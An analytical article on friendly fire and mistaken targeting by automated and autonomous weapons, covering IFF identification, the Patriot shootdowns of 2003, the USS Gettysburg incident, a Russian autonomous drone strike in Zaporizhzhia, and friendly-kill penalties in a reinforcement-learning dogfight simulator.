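# Friendly fire and mistaken targets in autonomous weapons, and the use of penalties to prevent them

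## What counts as friendly fire by an autonomous weapon, and how does a weapon tell friend from foe?

Friendly fire, which military writers also call fratricide, is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. It long predates autonomous weapons. On a foggy evening in November 1758, two detachments of British troops in Pennsylvania, one of them under George Washington, apparently mistook each other for the French, and between 13 and 40 men died. *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, retells the episode. The US Congress had asked for the study after the Gulf War of 1991, in which friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat. That share, 24 percent, seemed unusually high compared with the 2 percent that military writers usually quoted. The Office concluded that the 2 percent figure was wrong. Casualty surveys from the Second World War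 and Vietnam suggested that 15 to 20 percent may be normal.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. This follows the Pentagon's definition, which has barely changed in over a decade. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the 2012 and 2023 versions of the Pentagon's directive and found that the drafters had cut the word "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as a person. A weapon that a person supervises and can override still counts if it can select and attack a target without that person's input. Automated weapons are a wider category, in which software performs some of the steps of finding, classifying and engaging a target, whether or not a person approves the shot. This category includes the Patriot air-defense missile, which brought down two allied aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war. The Los Angeles Times'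 *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* described two soldiers per battery working from screens of icons marked friend, foe or unknown, and an automated mode in which the radar could lock onto a target without them.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complained that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, objected that the Pentagon's wording includes missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar transmitters, and even landmines. Stricter definitions exclude too much. Britain's defense ministry once reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand higher-level intent, which let it say that it had no such weapons. For studying friendly fire, the broad wording seems better, because a landmine kills its owner's troops as readily as a more sophisticated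 weapon does. Lundgren and Wood also objected, with less emphasis than the point deserves here, that a definition based on what a weapon "can" do leaves out one that has broken down. A broken weapon is an obvious candidate for hitting the wrong target. They added the words "if properly functioning" so that a faulty autonomous weapon still counts as one.

On December 6, 2026, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", two days after an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an official confirmed American forces had fired on the jet; the pilot ejected and was in good condition. The Pentagon's spokesman argued that there is nothing friendly about such fire and that troops deserve accurate terminology (Frank, *Pentagon Drops Term 'Friendly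 Fire' After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*). The new term may not be more accurate. In ordinary English it would also cover a missile that hits a school or a decoy, yet the Pentagon confines it to attacks by friendly units on American or allied forces. It also implies that the fault lies in targeting, when the problem often starts earlier. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that when the US Army sorted 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam by cause, it attributed 45 percent to coordination problems, 26 percent to misidentification and 19 percent to inexperience.

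Misidentification means assigning a detected object to the wrong class, such as mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile. It can cause friendly fire, but either can happen without the other. If a weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and fires on it, the victims are civilians, so this is misidentification but not friendly fire. A gun can also identify an enemy drone correctly, miss it, and hit a friendly trench behind it. Better recognition software would not prevent this kind of friendly fire, though better aim or a rule against firing in that direction might.

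Misses used to matter a great deal. A British inquiry early in the Second World War found that, of the bomber crews who reported attacking their assigned target, only a fifth had dropped their bombs within five miles of it. According to the Office's general chapter, *Avoiding Fratricide*, ordnance now nearly always goes where the shooter aims it, and friendly fire overwhelmingly comes from aiming at the wrong thing. The Pentagon's directive covers both misses and mistaken targets with the phrase "unintended engagements". Its 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed human error, malfunctions, coding errors, jamming and decoys among the possible causes.

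### The steps of an engagement

An air-defense battery guarding an airfield, for example, first has to detect a signal, such as a radar echo, a spot of heat or a sound. Software compares the signal with the background noise and reports anything that stands out by more than a set threshold. A low threshold makes the software report birds and weather too, while a high one makes it miss small drones.

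Next the system has to track the object by joining successive detections into a path with a speed and a heading. Software does nearly all of this in a modern radar. A track can break if two aircraft flying close together merge into one echo, or if one passes behind a mountain. When a distinct echo reappears, the operator no longer knows which aircraft it belongs to or where that aircraft took off. A correct identity can then end up attached to the wrong aircraft.

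Classifying an object means deciding what kind of thing it is. In *Avoiding Fratricide*, a ground gunner first asks whether the blob in the thermal sight is a warm rock or a vehicle, then whether it has wheels or tracks, then whether it is a tank or a personnel carrier. Software for this step has changed the most in recent years. Developers once wrote classification rules by hand but now train models on large collections of examples. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists models that recognize soldiers, tanks and aircraft in live sensor feeds, and others that analyze heat, radar and seismic data. The models typically output a score for each class, so someone still has to set the score needed to accept a classification.

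Identifying an object means determining whose side it is on, and even a perfect classification of its type may not settle that. Telling a truck from a tank is often easier than telling whether the truck is one's own. Combat identification is the military term for the whole process of deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. It draws on the object itself and on what the shooter knows of the battle, such as where friendly units are supposed to be.

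Once a target is confirmed as an enemy, a person or the software must still decide whether to attack it, because it may be out of range or less urgent than another target nearby. Software can rank the targets and recommend one to a person, who may accept it without enough checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In an autonomous weapon, the software makes the choice itself. Either way, the choice depends on the rules of engagement, which are the standing orders on when to shoot, and on the legal duty to verify targets.

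After the decision, the weapon must fire, and many weapons must then guide the munition to its target. A shell cannot be called back, but a missile or drone may keep sensing and steering for some time. Wood and colleagues describe "last mile targeting", in which software takes over a drone's final approach, for instance after the drone loses its link to the operator. Even after a sound decision, the weapon can hit the wrong target if its seeker locks onto a different object from the one the operator chose. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires a system that cannot keep an engagement within its set limits to end it or consult the operator before continuing.

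One reason to separate the steps, even though they may take only seconds, is that correct information at any of them can stop the accident. *Avoiding Fratricide* cites a computer simulation of land combat in which friendly fire disappeared entirely when forces had perfect knowledge of where everyone was, and also when they had perfect identification instead. So one vendor may promise to prevent 75 percent of friendly fire with better maps and another may promise the same with better identification, and both may be right, because they are largely counting the same accidents.

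### IFF, and what silence means

The oldest electronic identification method is IFF (identification friend or foe), in which a friendly craft answers a radio query with a coded reply. Militaries developed it alongside radar in the Second World War, because radar could detect aircraft too far away to see but showed them only as featureless blips.

The Office's chapter on aircraft, *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, describes the Mark XII, the American standard of the late twentieth century. An interrogator sends a query at 1.03 gigahertz in the same direction as the radar beam, so that the operator can match the reply to a particular blip. A transponder on the aircraft replies at 1.09 gigahertz in all directions. In the encrypted military mode, the query opens with four timing pulses, followed by up to 32 pulses of enciphered data that prove it comes from a friend. The transponder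 replies only if the cipher is valid, sending three pulses after one of 16 possible delays. NATO countries began moving to a newer encrypted mode around 2016, which also works by query and reply.

A valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, since an enemy would have to forge it, but silence proves very little. The silent aircraft may be hostile, a light civilian plane that carries no transponder, or a friend whose transponder has failed or holds the wrong cipher key. It may also belong to an ally with incompatible equipment, a constant concern for a mixed team (a friendly side made up of different kinds of members, such as several nations). Or the pilot may have switched the transponder off. Several experienced pilots told the Office that over Vietnam they turned theirs off as soon as they entered enemy airspace, because they feared that a query from either side would trigger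 a reply and give them away.

How much weight a missing reply should carry depends on the base rate, the share of friendly, hostile and other objects among everything the weapon meets. Suppose 100 friendly aircraft and 5 enemy aircraft are in the air, and 1 friendly transponder in 20 is out of action. If a battery queries them all, five friends and five enemies will fail to reply, so a battery that fires at silent aircraft would be firing at friends half the time. With 100 enemy aircraft instead of 5, the same equipment would get no reply from 100 enemies and 5 friends. The Office concluded that in wars where the United States dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, and a missing reply will probably not justify a shot.

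A correct reply does not prove that a craft is friendly. An enemy may record a genuine reply and play it back, which engineers call spoofing, or jam the exchange so that friendly craft seem not to answer. Encryption with frequently changing keys makes spoofing much harder, but it adds daily work. Some American air-defense units in Europe claimed that handling the secret keys was so onerous that it stifled their training with the system. The system also gives little protection until nearly every friendly craft carries a set, because a craft without one cannot reply.

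### Identification without a reply

In 2001 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, distinguished three kinds of identification system: those that query a target and wait for an answer, those that detect its radio emissions or sound, and those that share regular updates of friendly positions. The second kind needs no help from the target, and neither do methods that use its shape, heat, radar signature or flight path. Some of these methods can supply positive evidence that a target is an enemy, which IFF cannot.

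Radar can help identify an aircraft, but it has limits. The spinning blades of a jet engine slightly shift the frequency of the echo in a pattern specific to that type of engine. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* points out that this identifies only the engine, and the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport use the same type. A radar with very short pulses can pick out separate parts of an airframe, and software can compare the result with a stored catalog, but the catalog must cover every potentially hostile aircraft from every angle. Some aircraft also look alike from certain angles. The Soviet-designed Su-27 fighter resembles the American F-14 when seen head-on, and from some other angles its forward part looks like an F-16's.

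Even with sharper sensors, a signature shows what an object is but not who owns it. During the Cold War, a weapon's type almost always indicated its side, since each alliance built its own weapons. But in the Gulf War, Syria fought on the American side with the same Soviet tanks that Iraq had, and Iraq flew the same French-made aircraft as France. Identification by type can still work if the two owners fit different radios or engines, but it has to rely on much finer differences.

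Location and behavior can help identify a target when its appearance does not. If a surveillance aircraft watches a plane take off from an enemy airfield and never loses the track, few people would dispute that the plane is an enemy. Commanders can also reserve a block of airspace for missiles, order all friendly aircraft to stay out, and treat anything inside as hostile. These inferences are reliable only while friendly forces are where they should be. In the Gulf War, some American armored vehicles lost their way and cut across the general direction of advance, so other Americans took them for Iraqis. A similar shortcut is to treat every aircraft in a formation as hostile once one of them is known to be. This is usually right, but it misidentifies a friendly fighter that is chasing an enemy. The American services agreed that no single measurement would be adequate to identify an enemy and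 that they would have to combine several.

### Fire or hold

Whatever the evidence, the weapon ends up either firing or holding. Setting those two actions against the truth about the object gives four outcomes.

| | The object is hostile | The object is friendly or civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Correct engagement: the threat is gone if the shot hits | Friendly fire, or an attack on civilians; with modern weapons the first shot is often fatal |
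| Hold | Missed enemy: it may go on to strike the ship, base or crew that held fire | Correct restraint: little lost beyond time |

Militaries don't order their weapons to hold fire whenever in doubt because of the bottom left cell, the missed enemy. How much harm a missed enemy can do depends on what is behind the shooter, and *Avoiding Fratricide* contrasts two cases. A single attacker that gets through to an aircraft carrier can disable it for a long time, so in wartime the US Navy presumed an approaching aircraft hostile unless it could show that it was friendly or at least no threat. Fighters defending a wide area with several layers of missiles behind them could presume the opposite, because the next layer would get another chance at any intruder they let pass. A tank crew's situation is closer to the carrier's, because the tank that shoots first usually wins and a crew that hesitates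 may die.

IFF helps the carrier's defenders because they assume an unidentified contact is hostile and need a reliable way to prove that it is a friend. It adds little for the area defenders, who assume a contact is friendly and need a way to prove that it is an enemy.

Safeguards against friendly fire can therefore be too strict. The Office sketched total losses as a U-shaped curve. As the rules tighten, deaths from friendly fire fall but deaths from enemy fire rise, and past some point the second effect outweighs the first. The Office based the curve on reasoning rather than data, and real cases are hard to confirm. After the Gulf War, critics alleged that strict identification rules had let an Iraqi fighter escape and that it later shot down an American jet. The Pentagon was uncertain but thought a missile from the ground had shot the jet down.

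Someone who builds combat software has to build these four outcomes into the program. One method is reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The result is a policy, a learned rule that turns what the system observes into an action. In a toy example, red and blue squares cross a screen, and a gun earns one point for every red square it destroys. At first the program fires at random. Over thousands of rounds, training strengthens the choices that tended to score. Because a wasted shot loses no points, the gun may well end up shooting at everything, including blue squares. A friendly-kill penalty is a negative reward for destroying a member of one's own side. In this example, it subtracts points for each blue square destroyed, which pushes the policy toward sparing them, provided that the program receives the colors correctly.

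## What has happened when automated weapons hit the wrong target?

There are few public cases of automated weapons hitting the wrong target, and in most of them people also made serious mistakes. If a crew misreads a good display, the accident is weak evidence about the dangers of autonomy, so in each case it matters which steps were decided by software and which by people. The fullest evidence about software's role comes from the Patriot missile in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

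### The Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot units to stop ballistic missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, the units had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. American Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft because the software had classified each one as a missile.

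The first was a British Tornado, a few days into the war. *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, a Brookings article by the journalist Kelsey Atherton, recounts how the computer at an American Patriot battery mistook the jet for an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The crew acted on the computer's recommendation, fired in self-defense and killed both men on board. A Royal Air Force inquiry blamed several factors, including the way Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, the automatic operation of the batteries and the lack of an IFF signal from the Tornado. Either the jet's transponder or the battery's ability to receive its reply had failed. The crew was also short of other information because the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio, through another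 battery.

In the second case, the software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. The operator approved the shot, which killed the pilot. He did so "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report quoted by Brookings.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) showed that the Army had evidence of a flaw in Patriot before the two accidents. A series of operational tests had indicated that the system's software sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and warnings about it did not make their way into training or operating procedures. Patriot crews believed that the system would not confuse a fighter jet with a ballistic missile. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had helped to assess the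 accidents for the general who commanded Fort Bliss, where the Army trained its air defenders.

Hawley counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war. Nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles and two were these accidents, so 18 percent of the engagements were friendly fire. The Defense Science Board instead compared the accidents with the amount of air traffic. Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot units engaged 9 enemy missiles, a ratio the board gave as 4,000 to 1. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about 1 in 20,000.

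Both figures are based on the same two shots. The 18 percent is a poor guide to how often the software misjudged a friendly aircraft it was tracking, since by the board's estimate there may have been millions of chances to do so. It is more useful for judging how far to trust a Patriot unit that is about to fire, but the sample is tiny. With 2 accidents in 11 engagements, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2 to 52 percent.

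The Defense Science Board found that the accidents came from complex chains of failures. There was often too little data to establish exact causes, but the board identified three shortfalls. One was that the encrypted mode of the IFF system performed very poorly. It had done just as badly in many training exercises, and the board's task force said it was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it.

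The second shortfall was that the different air-defense systems shared little information. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Navy ships had neither the communication links to pass tracks to one another nor the means of matching one sensor's tracks to another's, though people tended to assume that they did both routinely. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Its closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak.

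The board's third finding was that the weapon's operation was largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That would make sense under a heavy missile attack, when operators have only seconds to act and most fast objects in the sky are hostile. But in this war there were only a handful of missiles among thousands of friendly flights.

The Defense Science Board counted a third friendly fire incident involving Patriot, which Hawley's tally of engagements leaves out. An American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site, so the incident should not be counted as an error by Patriot's software.

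Both shootdowns seem best explained by a wrong classification by software that people then failed to catch. Atherton argued in the Brookings article that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the loss of the Tornado. That seems too strong, because by the same account soldiers fired the missile, and a working IFF exchange could have stopped them. Hawley warned against blaming the operators too heavily, because they had largely done what the Army trained them to do. The assessment traced their failures to decisions that developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Those were also human errors, but better operators on the night could not have undone all of them.

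The board recommended fixing the IFF system, giving operators more control and setting up safe corridors for aircraft returning to base. The Army later changed how crews use the weapon. According to Brookings, its air-defense manual now allows Patriot crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether and when to fire. Crews may use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically do.

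The manual-mode rule depends on how the software classifies an object. In 2003 the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Both would have fallen under the exception, so the rule by itself would not have required a manual decision in either of the accidents that prompted it. It is still useful for protecting friendly aircraft that the system correctly recognizes as aircraft.

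### Warships and their own side's aircraft

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board. The ship carried an early version of Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. An expert told the American Homefront Project (2025) that the people watching the display thought they saw an F-14 fighter descending to attack them. The dead were civilians, so this was a misidentification but not friendly fire. By this account, people made the identification, so the case shows the dangers of confusing displays and frightened crews more than those of autonomy.

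The same article, written in January 2025, called accidental shootdowns rare and named the Vincennes as the last one before a recent accident in the Red Sea. It presumably meant shootdowns by American warships, since Patriot missiles had shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Even so, an allied ship had already had a near miss.

On February 27, 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 drone over the Red Sea. Both missed, and the drone continued its mission. The frigate had just arrived to help protect merchant ships from drone and missile attacks by the Houthis, a Yemeni militia. Sprenger (2024), in *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*, relayed a German report that the crew had asked nearby allies about the drone, which was flying with its transponder off, before firing. Nothing in the account suggests that software misclassified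 the drone. Apparently no ally had identified it to the crew as friendly. The Americans operating the drone knew it was theirs, but that information did not reach the ship in time.

Ten months later, in the early hours of December 22, 2024, the crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and hit one of them. Some hours before, the carrier's jets had struck Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the two men in the first jet watched a missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned toward them. They ejected before it hit, and rescuers recovered them.

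The crew of the second jet, about a minute behind, saw the explosion and then another missile coming toward them. The pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. The aircrew had seen the missile's motor burn out, while The Washington Times (2025) reported that it deactivated before impact. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the cruiser's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

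The crew of the Gettysburg had identified the first jet as a Houthi cruise missile, partly because of equipment faults. The ship's IFF system had been failing on and off for weeks, sometimes displaying out-of-date replies and sometimes failing to match replies to radar tracks. The fault that night was in the ship's system, although a missing reply usually makes people suspect the aircraft. Link 16, the data link on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also become unreliable and went down for about three hours that evening. A Navy officer told reporters that other Aegis ships, not just cruisers, had the same IFF fault. TWZ reports that the Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

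Several other sources of information failed at about the same time. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its own helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar plane overhead had trouble with its radar. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships because the Houthis had responded sooner than the Americans expected, and this reassignment surprised the cruiser's captain. The air-defense plan for the night had not reached every unit. Crew members on watch aboard the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

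A change of watch probably made things worse. The Washington Times reports that new operators took over in the ship's combat information center, where the crew tracks contacts and directs weapons, while the jets were on their way back. The new operators did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning, and the returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. An operator who thinks IFF is working will assume that an unknown contact has failed to identify itself, which is far more alarming than a contact the ship has no means of identifying.

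The investigators held that the equipment faults did not excuse the captain's decision to fire, which was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available", and that people at several levels could have prevented it. Even with the faults, several pieces of data should have shown that the jets were friendly. In one finding quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), the Navy blamed too little training together, a lack of cohesion across the carrier's group of ships, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which is the Navy's term for crew members speaking up when a superior is going wrong. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident.

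The U.S. Navy said it had taken appropriate accountability actions but did not publish what they were, and a new captain took over the ship about a month after the accident. The evidence indicates that a person, not a program, decided to attack the jets while relying on faulty instruments. The software failed to provide an identification that it should have provided, which was a serious failure, but it would be a mistake to count the Gettysburg incident as a failure of autonomy. Doing so might even lead to the wrong remedy, since a person was already making the decision.

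The investigation also shows how little time there is to correct a mistake. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." According to Marine Corps Times, the officer responsible for overseeing the engagement gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute. A prompt order might have protected the other aircraft in the air, but it would have had to come within that minute to stop the second shot.

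### Aircraft lost in the Iran war

In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15E fighters. Toropin attributes the losses to the Kuwaitis but doesn't describe how they came to fire, so the case is hard to use as evidence for or against automation. An air-defense crew can shoot down a friendly aircraft either by trusting a wrong label on a screen or by overruling a correct one. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* reported that one of the pilots had to eject again about a month later, when a missile hit his jet over Iran.

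A US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026. In a preliminary assessment, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, blamed "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Iran's armed forces had already said that the other aircraft was also an F-16, which Central Command neither confirmed nor denied in its statement. Little is known about why the jet was targeted, and it is unclear whether anything hit it directly before it went down (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

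If the other aircraft had a pilot, the starting assumption should be that a person decided to fire, perhaps because of what a radar or identification system displayed. The investigation is still under way and may change that assumption. For now, the case shows that American forces still attack their own aircraft by mistake, but it is too early to count it as evidence against autonomous weapons.

The circumstances do resemble those in the Red Sea. Central Command said the accident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats against merchant ships and American forces. On the night of the Gettysburg's mistake, the defenders were also expecting hostile drones and missiles while friendly aircraft were in the air. The Patriot crews of 2003 were prepared for missiles too. Defenders who expect an attack can easily mistake a friendly aircraft for a hostile drone or missile if nothing clearly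 shows that it is friendly.

### An enemy drone mistaken for a friend

The opposite error, holding fire because an enemy looks like a friend, may have killed three American soldiers on January 28, 2024, when a drone struck Tower 22, a small US outpost in Jordan. American officials said at first that an American drone had been returning to the base at about the same time, and that the defenders may have confused the two.

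Other early accounts suggested that the defenders never detected the attacking drone, which may have flown too low. That would be a much simpler failure than misidentifying it. The case shows that mistaking an enemy for a friend can be as deadly as the reverse, but it is weak evidence for any claim about automated identification, because software did not decide to hold fire in either version.

### A drone with no operator, Zaporizhzhia, 2026

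On July 6, 2026, a small winged Russian drone killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. People had approved the Patriot shots in 2003 and the Gettysburg's in 2024, but apparently nobody was in a position to approve or stop this drone's final attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarizes the findings of Ukrainian officials and experts, which The New York Times had published. People had sent the drone to a particular gas station, but its software was supposed to choose the exact target on the last stretch of the flight. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognize propane tanks.

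The drone failed to get around a building near the gas station and exploded before reaching the tanks. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. NTB's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian wire report, says that the drone crashed into a wall and that the wreckage killed them.

If the account is right, the software may have recognized the propane tanks correctly and then failed to steer to them. In that case, the strike was not a misidentification, and better recognition would not have helped the three people who died. It was not friendly fire either. A more capable drone might not have done less harm, since an explosion among propane tanks at a gas station might have killed more people. The people who chose a gas station in a city as the destination are responsible for that choice, whatever the software did afterward.

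Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives fairly good evidence that the drone had no operator. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars inside such drones. The one in the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, so they could examine its stored terrain images, which would let the drone keep to its course, and code that they said listed the kinds of targets it could recognize.

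The evidence that the drone chose its own target is weaker. A drone following stored images of the ground to a fixed point would also need no antenna and send no radio signals. The code suggests that the drone chose its target, but the public knows about the code only from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. The Times's reporters saw and photographed the hardware in two other drones, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The news stories about the case do not corroborate one another, because they all retell the same investigation.

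Despite these doubts, this case fits the definition of an autonomous weapon better than the others in this section. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it the first documented instance of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that the experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Both descriptions concern only Russian weapons, so they don't rule out earlier killings by other autonomous weapons.

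More such cases seem likely. According to Meduza, Ukraine says Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defense minister said Ukrainian forces were testing systems that select their own targets in Russian-held Crimea, where no deaths from them have been reported. In both places the drones fly over enemy-held territory, so they meet few of their own troops and don't need to tell friend from foe. A drone trained only to recognize a type of object would be much more dangerous to its own side near the front line, where both armies may have the same kinds of trucks and fuel tanks.

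## How is a penalty for killing teammates built, and what has it done in simulation?

Researchers have tried friendly-kill penalties in simulators, in games and on small laboratory robots. None of the experiments used a fielded weapon, and nothing in the public accounts of the Patriot, Gettysburg or Zaporizhzhia cases suggests that those weapons learned when to fire through reinforcement learning. The experiments do give some idea of how such a penalty affects software that must win a fight as well as spare its teammates.

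The most detailed case comes from Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), who trained software to fly small teams of fighter aircraft against each other in simulated dogfights. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents the simulator as a cheap and safe way to explore tactics. Four of the six authors work at IDSIA, an AI research institute in Lugano, and the other two at Armasuisse, the Swiss defense procurement agency.

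### The simulator and its scoring

In the simulation, every aircraft stays at the same altitude and can change only its heading and speed. One of the two types of aircraft turns faster and carries rockets as well as a cannon with a range of 2 kilometers. The other has no rockets, but its cannon has a range of 4.5 kilometers. Each cannon fires into a narrow cone ahead of the aircraft and destroys an aircraft inside the cone with a fixed probability, 70 percent for the first type and 85 percent for the second. Cannon fire can also destroy a teammate that crosses in front of the firing aircraft.

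The software that does the fighting receives its own position, speed, heading and ammunition, along with the position and direction of the nearest enemy and the nearest teammate. The enemy's and teammate's figures always occupy separate, fixed places in the input, so the software never has to work out which is which. The authors call this a perfect-information setting. Friendly kills in this simulator therefore happen because a teammate is in the line of fire, not because the software misidentifies it, as Patriot's software did with friendly aircraft in 2003. The penalty may teach an aircraft to watch its line of fire, but it can't teach it to tell teammates from enemies.

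The scoring for the fighting software has four parts.

| Event | Points for the aircraft |
|---|---|
| It destroys an enemy | +1 to +2 |
| An enemy destroys it | −2 |
| It destroys a teammate | −2 |
| It leaves the map | −5 |

The reward for destroying an enemy varies because it is the sum of two terms:

kill reward = *a* + (*c*max − *c*rem) / *c*max

Here *a* is a scaled angle that is largest when the enemy is flying directly away from the shooter, so a kill from behind earns more than a head-on one. *c*max is the ammunition the aircraft started with, and *c*rem is the ammunition it has left. The second term was meant to encourage efficiency, but as printed it grows with the share of ammunition already spent, so an aircraft earns more for a kill if it has fired a lot beforehand. If the code follows the printed formula, the scoring slightly favors heavy shooting, which increases the risk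 to any aircraft flying in front of the shooter.

After each step, the simulator checks which aircraft were shot down and who shot them, and applies the penalty for any friendly kill. It has a complete record of every aircraft's side, so it always penalizes the right aircraft. The training algorithm then uses two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which picks the actions, and the critic estimates how many points the aircraft will collect from its current situation. Suppose the critic estimates 0.8 points, and the actor fires, destroys a teammate, loses 2 points and earns nothing else. The result is 2.8 points worse than the estimate, so the algorithm makes firing less likely in similar situations. If the actor had instead destroyed an enemy worth 1.5 points, the result would have been 0.7 points better than the estimate, and the algorithm would have made firing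 more likely. Each update can change the policy only a little, so the policy needs many episodes to learn to hold fire.

The penalty exists only during training. Afterward the actor alone flies the aircraft, with no score and no separate check for teammates before a shot. If the aircraft holds fire when a teammate is in the way, it does so because training made firing unlikely in similar situations.

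### Adding up some episodes

Selmonaj and colleagues chose the numbers so that an aircraft would lose more points for a failure than it earns for a kill. They thought it would be counterproductive if an aircraft that failed could still finish with a positive total. A few sample episodes, in which each enemy kill is assumed to be worth 1.5 points, show how far they succeeded.

| What the aircraft does | Sum | Total |
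|---|---|---|
| Destroys one enemy, then an enemy destroys it | 1.5 − 2 | −0.5 |
| Destroys one enemy and one teammate | 1.5 − 2 | −0.5 |
| Destroys two enemies, then leaves the map | 3 − 5 | −2 |
| Destroys two enemies and one teammate | 3 − 2 | +1 |

The third episode is the authors' example of a case that should end below zero, and it always does, since two kills can earn at most 4 points. The fourth episode goes against their principle, because two enemy kills earn between 2 and 4 points, and an aircraft that destroys two enemies and a teammate therefore finishes between 0 and +2. In a two-against-two fight, that aircraft has destroyed every other aircraft, including its only partner, and has lost no points overall. The penalty would have to be larger than 4 to prevent this.

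An aircraft that destroys both enemies and spares its partner gets 3 points, compared with 1 if it also shoots its partner, so the scoring still favors sparing the partner whenever doing so loses no points elsewhere. The size of the penalty matters when the aircraft has to choose between protecting a teammate and taking a shot. The ratio of the penalty to the kill reward implies how likely a clean kill must be before firing raises the expected score.

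The sums also leave out discounting. In training, each step of delay multiplies a point's value by 0.95. This doesn't affect cannon fire, which takes effect at once. If a rocket takes 14 steps to reach a teammate, the penalty is worth only about 1 point at launch. But the reward for hitting an enemy at the same distance shrinks by the same factor, so the balance between the two stays the same.

The penalty for leaving the map is two and a half times the penalty for killing a teammate. The authors expected aircraft to leave the map less often than they shot each other down, and they wanted the rarer event to have a noticeable effect on training. The penalties are therefore settings for a learning algorithm, not a ranking of how bad the events are. By the same reasoning, if friendly kills become rare as training goes on, a penalty of 2 points may have little further effect, and the last few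 accidents could be the hardest to train away.

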